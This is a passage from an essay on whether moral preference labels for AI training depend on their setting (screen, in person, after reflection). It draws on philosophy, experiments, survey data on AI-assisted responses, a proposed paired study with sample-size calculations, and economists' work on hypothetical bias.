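Longer reflection on a screen can also change answers. Ye and colleagues had five computer science students choose a contested request from CoVal, rank four possible answers and describe the ideal one. After about ten minutes of ranking, the students spent about 35 minutes exploring a tree of AI-generated answers and the assumptions behind them. Two changed their ideal answer. One of them first wanted an assistant to begin with the harm done by skin-whitening products, but later preferred historical and commercial context, followed by a question about what the user wanted to know. Two others still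 wanted the assistant to refuse but added a reason or an offer of help. The fifth kept the same ideal answer but listed more things to consider.

This group is too small to yield a rate, and the students didn't rank the original answers again, so we don't know whether any label would have flipped. The new considerations also came from an AI system, so a student who changed her mind may have reflected, or the system may have persuaded her. Two of the five ended up less confident. A company could easily mistake this for a failure of the method, but those students may simply have seen that the question was harder than they thought.

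Arzberger and colleagues asked 30 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of short texts and explain how their own backgrounds had shaped their judgments. Some reconsidered their views, and some found the exercise emotionally demanding. The two rounds of labelling took 32 minutes on average and, at £9 an hour, cost almost £5 per person. Broukhim and colleagues' participants needed 79 seconds to read and rate a pair of replies. Companies that want millions of labels have a reason to prefer the quicker method, even if more of the slower answers would count as endorsements.

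Real users are even harder to study this way. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that a platform can't require its users to answer the same question again, so it can't easily tell a stable preference from a passing one.

### Answers that no person gave

A screen also lets people pass the question to a chatbot. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) give the best estimate of how often this happens. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with records of the studies those people completed on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. People had used ChatGPT for 1% of the 712,930 submissions, and the share did not rise noticeably over more than three years.

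That is reassuring, but the count leaves out other chatbots, which most of these people also used. About 55% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions involved attitudes, preferences or other personal answers, which are what preference data is supposed to capture. About half involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which are harder to check than written text. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly banning AI.

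An average rate of AI use among survey participants can hide large differences between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a survey about drones and privacy from the summer of 2025. Based on signs such as copying and pasting, Xu and Malkin suspected that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific had AI help with their written answers, compared with more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These figures come from 250 people, and the AI use was not confirmed. Someone who pastes in a written answer might also still give her own preferences when she only has to click.

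If 60% of people preferred reply A in the question about the brother but chatbots always chose B, support for A in the labels would fall to 59.4% when chatbots supplied 1% of them and to 12% when they supplied 80%. Neither study covers the specialist vendors that many AI companies hire, so nobody can tell from this evidence which figure is closer for commercial preference data.

Chatbots would also complicate any comparison between answers given on a screen and answers given in person. People can't easily consult a chatbot while a researcher sits beside them, so their in-person answers might differ only because they had to come up with those answers themselves.

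### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people gave moral preference labels for AI replies both on a screen and in front of someone the reply would affect. The closest test, *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2020), asked people which of two videos showed an animated character moving more like a human. One group used a laptop with a researcher in the room, and two other groups took part online. The researchers had predicted that the groups' preferences would differ, but found no difference.

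In each group, 24 people judged 15 pairs each, for 360 judgments per group. Even if all the judgments had been independent, a difference would have needed to be at least about ten percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. More importantly, everyone was looking at a screen, nobody could suffer from the answer, and the judgments were about gestures, which aren't a moral matter. The result suggests that a supervised room doesn't necessarily change ordinary preferences, but it doesn't show whether people's moral judgments would change in person, when someone could suffer from the answer.

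So the size and direction of the setting term for moral labels are unknown. The experiments with real consequences show how much this could matter. In the same units, the change from imagined to real stakes was about +1.0 in favour of the sacrifice for the students with the mice. For the children's meals, it was −0.9 among British participants and −1.0 among Chinese participants. Each of these changes is larger in size than the invented −0.6 and could reverse a 60–40 split in one direction or the other. But they come from different dilemmas and mostly reflect the stakes rather than the setting, so a company can't use any of them to correct its labels.

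The usual test of a reward model can't detect the effect of the setting either. Engineers hold back some of the clicks during training and check how well the model predicts them. Those clicks were made on the same kind of screen as the rest, so the setting affects them in the same way. A reward model could predict every one of them and still give the higher score to the reply that most people would reject in person.

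## Which setting should have authority

In the Cambridge shocks-for-money study, people who did the task for real money kept far more of it than people who only imagined the task said they would keep. In Cook County, judges set higher bail once they saw defendants on a television monitor instead of in the courtroom. Anyone who prefers the kinder answer would therefore trust the imagined task in Cambridge and the courtroom in Cook County. But if we trust a setting because we like the answers people give there, we can't then use the setting as evidence that those answers are correct.

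We could decide which setting should have authority in at least five ways before looking at the results. We could trust what people choose face to face, what they judge after calm reflection, what they say in the setting where an AI system will work, or what they say when the people affected can answer back. We could also favor no single setting and count only what people choose in all of them.

A setting that has authority over what a person endorses may not have authority over what is right. Suppose a participant in the Cambridge experiment kept £12 while a stranger got shocks, and he still stands by that choice after thinking about it for a week. Then his choice with real money showed what he endorses, and any more generous answer he might have given beforehand did not. It doesn't follow that he treated the stranger well, because the generous answer may be right even if hardly anybody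 who gives it would live by it.

### Face to face

The best argument for trusting choices made in person is that the people making them know what they are choosing between. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. Sobel thinks what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she accurately understood what each option would be like. He is writing about people's own welfare, but something similar seems true of moral choices. A person who has never watched someone take a shock, or held the money that would prevent it, has to guess what both experiences are like.

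The philosopher David Lewis made a related point about philosophical theories in general. He wrote that we have not really brought our opinions into balance if our theories disagree with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*).

Being there can inform a person, but it can also expose her to fear, embarrassment or an experimenter's orders, which can change her choice without telling her anything about the options. The economist George Loewenstein coined the term "hot-cold empathy gap" to describe how calm people fail to foresee the effect of strong feelings, and how people in the grip of a feeling underestimate how much it is affecting them. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998), employees chose a snack to eat a week later, and those who were hungry when they chose were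 more likely to pick something unhealthy. So a calm judgment on a screen may be a poor guide to what a person will do when frightened, and the choice she makes in fear may not match what she thinks a week later.

The gap can explain why the two answers differ, but it doesn't show which one to believe. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe the same problem with self-control. A person chooses one option a day in advance and the other when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation was further away when they made it. Others would trust the later one because people can appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude, "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

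Someone who favors in-person judgments can reply that we should ask people afterwards whether they stand by their choices. Most of the people who pushed the virtual man off the footbridge did not call it a mistake when interviewed minutes later, though about a quarter did. If people still stand by a choice once the feeling has passed, pressure is a less likely explanation for it. I think this reply works, but it gives authority to the later answer, which people reach by reflecting on the experience of being there.

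Someone who trusts judgments made in person has to accept the results in both cases. In Chicago, that means accepting the lower bail. In Cambridge, it means accepting that people care more about money, and less about a stranger's pain, than they think. A defender of in-person judgment could object, correctly, that the Deciders had only met the Receiver and made their choices in another room. But moving closer made no significant difference to people's choices in the experiment with human shocks, so we can't assume that the Deciders would have been more generous if the Receiver had been beside them.

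### Calm reflection

John Rawls wanted to test moral principles against people's judgments, and so he had to say which judgments were fit for the purpose. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he called them *considered judgments*. They come from reasonable, informed and sympathetic people of at least normal intelligence, and they meet several further conditions:

- The judge won't suffer for deciding one way or the other, and has nothing to gain personally.
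- The case involves an actual conflict of interests, which excludes hypothetical cases.
- The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
- The judge feels certain, and hasn't simply applied an ethical theory.
- Other competent judges, at other times and places, decide similar cases the same way.

Rawls thought that fear and partiality were well-known obstacles to justice. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) holds that a moral judgment counts only if the person making it is able to reach the right decision, is in suitable circumstances and wants to get it right. This excludes judgments made by people who are frightened, upset or likely to profit.

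A person judging the trolley problem alone at a screen meets only some of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment. She is calm and has nothing to lose, but the case is hypothetical, nobody on the tracks can tell her their side, and she may not feel certain of her answer. Rawls also said that if a third of competent judges decide one way, a third the other way and the rest don't know, none of their judgments is stable enough to count. By that standard, the sacrificial dilemmas that divide people most can't produce considered judgments.

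His conditions may also exclude good judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes someone with far-right commitments who also feels some attraction to equality and liberty, but without much confidence. A rule that admits only confident judgments would exclude that attraction while keeping the far-right commitments. The entry adds that someone can have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide well and still be confidently, grossly wrong. Calm reflection can therefore give us good evidence of what a person endorses without showing that she is right.

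*Ideal observer theories* try to close that gap by defining an act as right if and only if an ideal observer would approve of it. In Roderick Firth's version, which the Swiss university EPFL summarises online, the observer knows every nonmoral fact and is "omnipercipient", disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. An omnipercipient observer can imagine everything vividly, including what each person affected would go through. Firth's observer is dispassionate despite knowing everything about the victims, whereas someone clicking through dilemmas at home may be dispassionate because she knows almost nothing about them.

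No one can take up the standpoint of an ideal observer, and critics say we can't even guess how one would react. In *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006), the philosopher Jason Kawall replies that we only need to predict the observer's reactions reliably, and that we can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate. Ideal observer theory describes what makes acts right and leaves people free to decide by whatever method works best, including conversation and advice.

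That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't tell us which setting to use. To find out where people judge most reliably, we would need to compare their answers with the ideal observer's, and we have none of those. Kawall suggests learning instead from admirable people such as Dorothy Day, who opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933 and knew the poor intimately. If she is a good guide, it may be partly because she was close to the people her judgments concerned.

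David Enoch has a deeper worry about idealizing people's reactions, which Sobel recounts. It makes sense to put a new battery in your watch because the watch is supposed to track the time. If the time were whatever your watch showed, a new battery couldn't make it more accurate. Similarly, if what is good depends on our reactions, why should our calm, informed reactions count for more than the ones we actually have? Sobel replies that better information helps a person react to the option itself. He compares this to carefully testing which ice cream you like best. You might cleanse your palate between flavours, make sure you are equally hungry for each and vary the order, without assuming that any particular flavour is the correct answer. Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

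The case for the calm setting needs further support on either side of this dispute. If moral truth is independent of our reactions, someone has to show that calm people are better at recognising it. If it depends on our reactions, Sobel's reason for preferring informed ones is a reason to prefer whichever setting best conveys what the options are like, which may well be the in-person one.

Rawls's conditions, if applied strictly, exclude both sets of answers in Cambridge. The people who faced the real choice could take home up to £200, so they had too much to gain, and everyone else was judging a hypothetical case. The judges in Cook County had no money at stake, but their hearings lasted about 30 seconds, with a public defender who had never met her client, so they were not careful inquiries. Hearing the same cases in person would satisfy Rawls's conditions only if the judges also took longer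 over them.

### Debunking reactions to distance and force

Some philosophers distrust in-person moral reactions because of what causes them. They make *debunking arguments*, which challenge a belief on the grounds that the process that produced it is unrelated to whether it is true.

In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), Peter Singer gave an evolutionary explanation of people's responses to the footbridge dilemma. For most of human history, people could kill one another only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so we react more strongly to pushing someone than to pulling a switch. Singer saw no moral importance in whether a killing uses a method that was available a million years ago. Joshua Greene has made a similar argument from his experiments on personal force. If people refuse to push the man partly because pushing takes muscular effort, and that effort doesn't matter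 morally, then their refusal is weaker evidence that pushing him is wrong.

Selim Berker objected in "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009) that Greene's argument rests entirely on the premise that personal force is morally irrelevant. No brain scan or questionnaire can show this. It is a moral judgment, and whoever makes it relies on intuition as much as the person who won't push. Berker added that even if people refuse because of something irrelevant, we also have to ask whether people who give utilitarian answers are ignoring something relevant. Greene accepts that his argument needs a moral premise, but says that hardly anyone would reject this one, and that without the experiments we wouldn't know what our intuitions were responding to.

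Guy Kahane questioned whether the argument can be used so selectively. In "Evolutionary Debunking Arguments" (2011), he pointed out that evolution has probably also shaped our belief that pain is bad, which utilitarians rely on. If an evolutionary origin discredits the reluctance to push, it may discredit that belief too. He also noted that debunking assumes an independent moral truth that our intuitions can fail to match, just as Enoch's watch can be wrong only if the time doesn't depend on what it shows.

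If distance and force are irrelevant, people's answers up close and at a distance should match, but it isn't clear which answer should change. Singer has argued in both directions. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), he relied on people's reaction up close, arguing that if we would wade into a pond to save a drowning child, we should also help children who are starving far away. With the footbridge, he trusted the reaction people have at a distance and asked them to apply it up close.

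For example, how dangerous a defendant is doesn't depend on whether the judge at a bail hearing sees him on a monitor. So the judges were too harsh on television, too lenient in person, or somewhat wrong in both, but the irrelevance of the monitor doesn't tell us which. In the Cambridge study, the money gives a critic a stronger reason to discount the real choices than the distance does.

Debunking also doesn't help when the same value is on both sides. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane discuss a hospital director who has one liver available for two sick boys. The choice is agonising, but we can't resolve it by discounting an emotional reaction to one option, because the loss of either boy would presumably produce the same reaction.

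### The setting where the AI will act

A company that trains an AI assistant has a practical reason to collect people's preferences on a screen, because users will read the assistant's replies on one. By the same reasoning, a company building a robot to help in people's homes should ask people at home with the robot in front of them. People may want different things in different settings, and asking them in the setting where they will use the product avoids having to guess what they would want there.

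However, matching the setting also copies its faults. Under this rule, engineers building software to recommend bail for video hearings would train it on the decisions judges made by video. The software would learn the higher amounts, including whatever part of them came from a flickering black-and-white picture. In Cambridge, the rule would justify generous answers from software that gives advice about imaginary cases and selfish ones from software that handles people's money. People may also read a reply in one setting and face its consequences in another. The man whose brother has been taking their mother's money reads the assistant's advice on his phone, but he has to act on it at home.

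The best reply is that an AI system should act according to its role rather than its setting. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems, partly because they change over time and with context. They propose that AI systems instead follow "normative standards appropriate to their social roles". A general-purpose assistant should therefore do what a good assistant would do, which includes not assuming that what a person wants in one context is what she wants in another. When someone faces a hard choice, a good assistant helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is better. It also takes account of other people, and might refuse a request to harm them.

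Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that much of what engineers call preference data already works this way. An annotator who says which of two replies is less harmful is judging them against a standard, as a driving examiner judges a learner, and may not be saying which she would rather read.

If a moral judgment applies a standard, we can treat the effect of a setting as an error in applying it, and sometimes measure that error. Suppose a county agreed that bail should be the lowest amount that brings nearly all defendants back for trial. It could then check its records to see whether judges came closer to that amount by video or in person. It could not do the same for a judge who had only said which amount she preferred.

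But people still have to agree on the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate them, and those negotiations also need a setting, perhaps a video call or a crowded hall. People may want to impress whoever is watching, and a group may announce a consensus that its members don't privately hold. Replacing preferences with standards therefore moves the question of settings to an earlier stage, where people decide less often and can take more time.

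The people who apply the standards can also share a blind spot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators fail to notice some form of discrimination, a system that learns from the majority will fail to detect it too. This is one reason to include the people who would suffer from that discrimination.

### Hearing from the people affected

The case for hearing from the people affected by a decision is different from the case for having them present, because it depends on their being able to answer. A defendant can tell a judge that his criminal record contains a mistake, whether in person, through a lawyer or over a working video link. A mouse in a cage is present, but it can't tell the student with the button that she has overlooked something.

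Rawls made knowing the relevant facts a condition of a considered judgment because, as he put it, only by chance can someone reach a just decision without knowing them. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman, whom Kawall quotes, thinks conversation is the best way to get rid of bias, because people are bad at noticing their own prejudices but others can often see them. Someone thinking alone may therefore never discover her own prejudices, even if she is calm.

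Giving authority to in-person judgments risks giving too much weight to whoever gets to speak. At a bail hearing, the defendant can plead for himself, but a person he might hurt after his release probably doesn't know that the hearing concerns her. A hospital committee that meets one kidney patient and reads about another may favour the one it has met. Some people are also more persuasive or more frightening than others, for reasons unrelated to the strength of their claims.

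The natural response is to hear from more people, with written statements or representatives for those who can't come. This is slower, and it doesn't work for people who can't be identified yet, but it reduces the advantage of the person in the room. Much of the hearing could then take place on a screen.

Rawls and Zhi-Xuan et al. also disagree about what the people affected should be allowed to do. Rawls would hear them as witnesses, but his rule against personal gain stops them from being judges. Zhi-Xuan et al. suggest that developers might give them more power by choosing annotators from the groups most exposed to a harm, or even by giving some people a veto. In their example, most users say they would enjoy an AI system that can write copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders can refuse.

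I think there is much stronger reason to hear from the people affected by a decision than to always let them make it. The Receiver in Cambridge could have told the Decider how much the shocks hurt. But if he had controlled the £20, he would have had as strong an interest in spending it as the Decider had in keeping it. A veto makes more sense when someone already has a recognised right, as a copyright holder does.

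None of the Cambridge settings gave the Receiver a chance to object. The Deciders saw a video of his hand, and those who imagined the task saw even less of him, so this approach doesn't favour either answer. In Cook County it favours hearings in person, where a defendant could at least speak privately to his lawyer, over the video hearings the county held. It wouldn't necessarily favour hearings in person over video hearings with a clear picture and a lawyer beside the defendant.

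### Only what survives in every setting

Bernheim and Rangel take the most cautious approach. They keep all the settings and look for what they have in common. They record each choice with its *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that may affect what someone chooses but are not part of what she is choosing. Examples are the time of the decision, the order of the options and which option is the default.

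To decide whether a feature is an ancillary condition, they ask whether it would change if somebody else made the decision for the person choosing. The colour of a car stays the same whoever chooses the car, so colour belongs to the option. But if an AI system decided for a woman whether to expose her brother, she would no longer be choosing while he looked at her, so his gaze is an ancillary condition. If learning the decision from a machine would hurt him, that hurt is a consequence, and we should include it in the description of the option.

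They then define a ranking, which they write as P\*:

x P\* y if the person never chooses y when x is also available.

This ranking can't be circular. Suppose A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. If we offer the person all three, she can't choose any of them, because a higher-ranked option is always available. But she has to choose something, so the three rankings can't all be true. The ranking also never contradicts her choices in the settings we count, because no option can rank above one she chose when both were available.

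Suppose a woman finds out that her brother has been taking their mother's money. She can tell their mother today, give him a week to confess, or say nothing. Her rankings of these options in three settings follow, and we assume she always chooses the highest-ranked option available.

| Setting | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone at a screen | Tell today | Give a week | Say nothing |
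| At the table with her brother | Give a week | Say nothing | Tell today |
| A week later, after hearing from both | Give a week | Tell today | Say nothing |

She prefers giving him a week to saying nothing in all three settings, so that is the only ranking the framework gives us. She prefers telling today to saying nothing in every setting except at the table, and giving him a week to telling today in every setting except at the screen. The framework therefore rules out saying nothing but doesn't settle whether she should tell today or give him a week.

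Adding settings can only make the ranking less complete. If we included an evening when her brother was in tears and she would rather have said nothing, we would lose the one ranking we had. Removing settings can make the ranking more complete. If we drop the screen, giving him a week ranks above both alternatives, and if we keep only the screen, telling their mother today does.

So whoever decides which settings to count may also decide the answer, and the choices themselves can't justify that decision. We could ask the woman which of her choices to follow, but she would have to answer in some setting, and we would then need a reason to trust that setting. Bernheim and Rangel see no natural end to this regress. They also find problems with following whatever she chooses most often. Counting each setting once could give a different result from counting how often she is in each, and people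 may think best in a rare setting.

To justify dropping a setting, Bernheim and Rangel suggest looking for evidence that the person misunderstood the options there. Suppose someone chooses one thing when he hears the alternatives described and another when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that he had to read it in a dark room, we have a reason to ignore the second choice. They also mention American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of a car coming from the right. The visitors looked the wrong way for traffic, so stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit.

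The monitors in Cook County were close to being that dark room, since judges had particular trouble making out defendants with dark skin. This is a reason to drop the video decisions whether or not we like low bail. If we kept both settings, we could still rule out some amounts. The published rise implies average bail of about $41,000 before the switch to video and $62,000 after it. Suppose a judge would set bail for the same defendant at $41,000 in person and $62,000 over video, and in each setting prefers amounts closer to her choice there. We couldn't rule out any amount from $41,000 to $62,000, but we could rule out $80,000, because she would prefer $62,000 to it in both settings.

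The same reasoning applies to the Cambridge study, though nobody there took part in both versions, so we have to imagine one person who would keep nothing on paper and £12.52 in reality. No amount from nothing to £12.52 would be ruled out, and keeping all £20 would rank below keeping £12.52. If we wanted to narrow that range, the evidence about information would count against the paper answers, because people who got a fuller experience of the task, with no real money at stake, kept about as much as the Deciders did.

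That would leave us with the selfish answer in Cambridge and the lenient one in Chicago. This result would be troubling in a theory of right and wrong, but Bernheim and Rangel designed their framework to measure what is good for the person choosing. The framework may show that the Decider really prefers £12.52 to a stranger's comfort. Whether he was entitled to act on that preference also depends on the stranger's interests.

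Taking "never" literally also causes trouble, because people sometimes depart from their usual answers even when the setting hasn't changed, as Keswani and colleagues found with kidney patients. Someone who does so 10% of the time has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of giving her usual answer ten times in a row. With enough repetitions, almost every ranking would disappear. Bernheim and Rangel prove that small inconsistencies do little damage, but by "small" they mean that the person picks something close to her usual choice. An occasional switch from telling her mother to saying nothing isn't small in that sense. Anyone applying the framework to real answers will have to allow for some slips.

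Ghafouri and colleagues propose a similar test for AI training data. They say a genuine preference should stay the same under equivalent conditions, such as two wordings of one question. The test works well for wordings, but we can't assume that answering on a screen is equivalent to talking at a kitchen table. If the woman changes her mind at the table because she learns why her brother took the money, both preferences were genuine, and she has a better reason for the second.

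When we ask the woman which of her answers she stands by, we are asking her to make another choice, this time between her earlier ones, and Bernheim and Rangel see no reason in the choice data to give it a special status. But if we want to know what she endorses, her considered answer matters because it is what we are asking about. The setting can still influence it, so we should ask her more than once, in private and again after she has faced the people involved. If she gives the same answer each time, we have good evidence of what she endorses. To show that it is also right, she would need reasons that her mother and brother could examine too.

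## Measuring and correcting the gap between settings

A researcher who decides to trust one setting still needs to know how far answers from another differ from it, and can measure this directly by asking the same people the same questions in both. The experiments with real money and real shocks can't be used to calculate the gap for a new set of questions, because they used other questions and often compared different people.

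Suppose four volunteers have each earned £10, and three of them will lose it unless a participant takes the £10 from the fourth instead. In one session, she reads a short description of each volunteer on a screen. In the other, she sits at a table with four new volunteers. The researchers pay the volunteers according to her decision both times, so the stakes stay the same. In each session, she uses the same tablet to answer whether taking the money would be right and whether she will do it. The volunteers rotate between the settings so that a sympathetic face or story doesn't affect the results in only one setting.

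| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Both settings, screen first | Screen | In person |
| Both settings, in person first | In person | Screen |
| Comparison | Screen | Screen |

Half of the participants who answer in both settings start on the screen and half start in person, because people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. The comparison group answers on the screen twice, the same number of days apart, to show how often people change their answers when the setting stays the same. Everyone should agree to come to the laboratory before the researchers assign the groups. Otherwise the comparison group would include people who would not have come to answer in person.

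### Separating the setting from ordinary inconsistency

Suppose 12% of the comparison group change their answer between two screen sessions, and 25% of the others change theirs between the screen and the table. Let t be the share of people whose view really depends on the setting. Of the rest, 12% change their answer anyway. Of the people whose view does depend on the setting, 88% show it, because in the other 12% of cases a slip in one session hides the difference. So

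0.25 = 0.12(1 − t) + 0.88t = 0.12 + 0.76t,

which makes t about 0.17. Simply subtracting 12% from 25% would give 13%, which is too low because it misses the people whose slips hid a real difference.

The calculation assumes that people slip equally often in both settings. A 12% rate of change means each answer has about a 6% chance of being a slip. If people slipped 21% of the time in person, perhaps from nerves, 25% would change their answers even if the setting had no effect on anyone's view. A fourth group that answered in person twice would test for this, but it would be the most expensive group to run.

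The same data show how well one answer predicts the other. If half of the people say yes in each session, the phi coefficient is 0.76 between two screen sessions and 0.50 between the screen and the table. People's inconsistency on the screen limits the second figure to about 0.76, which makes that a better benchmark than a perfect correlation of 1.

To find out whether the average moved, the researchers can use McNemar's test, which compares the number of people who changed from no to yes with the number who changed from yes to no. If 25% change and the average moves by ten points, then 17.5% changed in one direction and 7.5% in the other. The number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting this is

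n = (1.96 × √0.25 + 0.84 × √(0.25 − 0.10²))² / 0.10² ≈ 194.

Detecting a difference between two separate groups, with 50% saying yes in one and 60% in the other, would take about 388 people in each. Detecting a five-point shift would take about 780 people even with the paired design.

A study of this size would measure t only roughly. With 194 people answering in both settings and another 194 in the comparison group, the 95% confidence interval around 17% would run from about 8% to 26%. Asking each person several questions would narrow the interval, but ten answers from one person give less information than one answer from each of ten people.

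### Asking which answer people stand by

Finally, the researchers should show the people who changed their minds both answers and ask which one they stand by. People may favour the answer they gave last, because they remember it better or don't want to disown it.

Running the sessions in both orders lets researchers estimate this bias. Suppose that, among people whose answers changed, 70% stand by their in-person answer when that session came last, and 50% do when the screen session came last. Averaging the two gives 60% support for the in-person answer, and coming last adds ten points to either answer. This works only if the bias is equally strong in both directions, which it may not be, since people probably remember four faces for longer than four paragraphs.

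The final question also has to be asked in some setting, so the researchers should randomly assign people to answer it on a screen or in an interview, some days after the second session. They should allow "neither" and "both" as answers. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, neither or an average. They think the answer depends on why the preference changed, so the researchers should also ask people the reason for any change.

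Only data from people whose judgments changed can help answer this question, and there would be about 48 of them among 194 participants. A result of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could easily come from an even split. Reliably distinguishing 60% from an even split would take about 780 participants.

### What people say they would pay

Environmental economists have struggled with a similar gap for decades. When an oil company pollutes a coast, a court may need to know how much the coast is worth to people who will never visit it, and no market price measures that value. In *contingent valuation*, researchers ask people in a survey what they would pay to prevent the damage. People tend to say they would pay more than they actually do when the money is real, which economists call *hypothetical bias*.

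*Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) combined 131 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid. The stated amounts were almost twice as high on average, according to *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018). *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) calculated the ratio of stated to real payments for 462 comparisons from 87 studies, some of which used a technique to reduce the bias.

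| Comparisons | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| Without a remedy | 2.52 | 1.58 |
| With a remedy | 1.42 | 1.08 |

The means are higher than the medians because the gaps in some comparisons were very large. In the typical comparison, people overstated what they would pay by 41%, much less than the usual summary of "about twice."

Nobody has found one correction that fits every case. It is unclear even how the type of good affects the bias. According to Atozou and colleagues, three earlier meta-analyses found less bias for private goods, such as groceries, than for public ones, such as clean rivers. A fourth found more bias for private goods, and a fifth found no significant difference.

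The average can also hide what individuals do. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment about keeping water in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn. More people said they would donate than donated when the researchers asked for cash, but those who said yes named about the same amounts as the real donors gave. Reducing every stated amount could therefore have produced the right total but the wrong individual donations.

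### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is a warning, which economists call *cheap talk*. Before asking the question, researchers tell participants that people often overstate what they would spend, and ask them not to. Crane reports that this reduced the gap by 41%. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, combined 67 studies and found that warnings lowered the stated amounts by about 20%. The two figures are consistent if, for example, people say $20 and pay $10, because closing 41% of the $10 gap brings the stated amount down to $15.90, which is about 20% lower.

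A warning might make people think harder about their budget, or they might infer from it that the researcher wants a lower number. Penn and Hu found that warnings worked better where the real bias was larger. This is some evidence that warnings make people think harder, although people who overstate by more can also lower their answers by more.

The second remedy, *consequentiality*, is to convince people that their answers matter. Crane reports a 95% reduction in the gap. Arrow and colleagues recommended presenting the question as a vote on whether to adopt a programme at a stated tax cost. Someone who believes the vote counts has a reason to answer honestly, because a yes could cost her money and a no could lose her the programme. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of single yes-or-no question as still in common use.

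The third is a *certainty follow-up*, in which people rate how sure they are of their answer and researchers count an unsure yes as a no. Crane gives a reduction of 99%. In *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, Penn and Hu (2023) found the follow-up more effective than a warning, but also found strong evidence that it can overcorrect.

The corrected estimate depends on the certainty cutoff. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would pay, but only 40 would. If 41 of the 60 rate their certainty at 8 or more out of 10, and 25 rate it at 10, a cutoff of 8 gives nearly the right answer, while a cutoff of 10 gives one that is too low. Researchers can find the right cutoff only by comparing survey answers with real payments, but they use surveys because they don't have payment data for every question.

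The reductions of 95% and 99% may be too optimistic as forecasts for a new survey, because the studies in a meta-analysis differ in many ways besides the remedy. In the figures from Atozou and colleagues, the mean overstatement is 42% with a remedy of any kind and 152% without one, so the gap is 72% smaller. Real payments are also an imperfect standard. Wuyang Hu told Crane that he takes them "with a grain of salt", because people spending money in an experiment aren't in a shop and sometimes know that someone is watching.

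### Which remedies suit moral questions

Two of these remedies depend on knowing the direction of the error. Economists can warn people against naming too high a figure because people usually err in that direction. Nobody could write the equivalent warning for sacrificial dilemmas, since real stakes moved answers about the mice and the children's meals in opposite directions.

Counting an unsure yes as a no has the same problem. In valuation it is the cautious choice, and Arrow and colleagues advised researchers to prefer methods that underestimate value when in doubt. But neither answer is the cautious one when someone is unsure whether to let one person suffer or two. Counting every unsure answer as a refusal would make the results more deontological because of the researchers' scoring rule.

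The certainty question is still worth asking, because researchers could use it in the paired study to test whether people who are unsure on the screen are more likely to change their answers in person. If they are, a company could use certainty ratings, which cost little to collect, to find the labels most likely to depend on the setting, without changing any of them.

Making answers consequential works only in part for moral judgments. Researchers can carry out one randomly chosen decision about money or meals, as Dickinson did with the $1 bonuses, but not a decision about killing. An AI company can truthfully tell annotators that their choices will affect how an assistant advises people, and they may take more care if they believe that their answers matter. The incentive is still weaker than in valuation, because a person who overstates what she would pay for a clean coast risks a higher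 tax bill, whereas the harm from a careless moral answer falls on somebody else.

When researchers can't use real stakes, they can make the imagined task more lifelike step by step, as FeldmanHall and colleagues did. They don't need to know the direction of the error in advance.

Economists also check whether answers change with the size of the problem. In one survey that Arrow and colleagues cite, people said they would pay as much to save 2,000 birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. The survey described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%, so people may have thought both numbers were small. The same check works for moral questions. If people accept a sacrifice as readily to save two lives as to save 200, researchers shouldn't treat their answers as a weighing of lives.

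Another of the panel's ideas may be more useful for AI training. Market researchers had found that surveys were better at showing which of two products people preferred than how much they wanted either. So Arrow and colleagues proposed that the government carefully value a few standard oil spills, and that later surveys ask whether preventing a new spill was worth more or less than preventing a standard one. Researchers could similarly study a few moral cases in both settings, then ask many people on a screen whether a new case is more or less acceptable than each of these. The method fails if the setting affects the new case differently from the standard ones. This might happen, because in virtual reality, answers to the footbridge dilemma mostly shifted more than answers to the switch dilemma.

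Economists mostly agree that they want to predict what people would really pay. But with moral questions, someone has to choose which setting to treat as the target before there is an error to correct.

### The price of meeting in person

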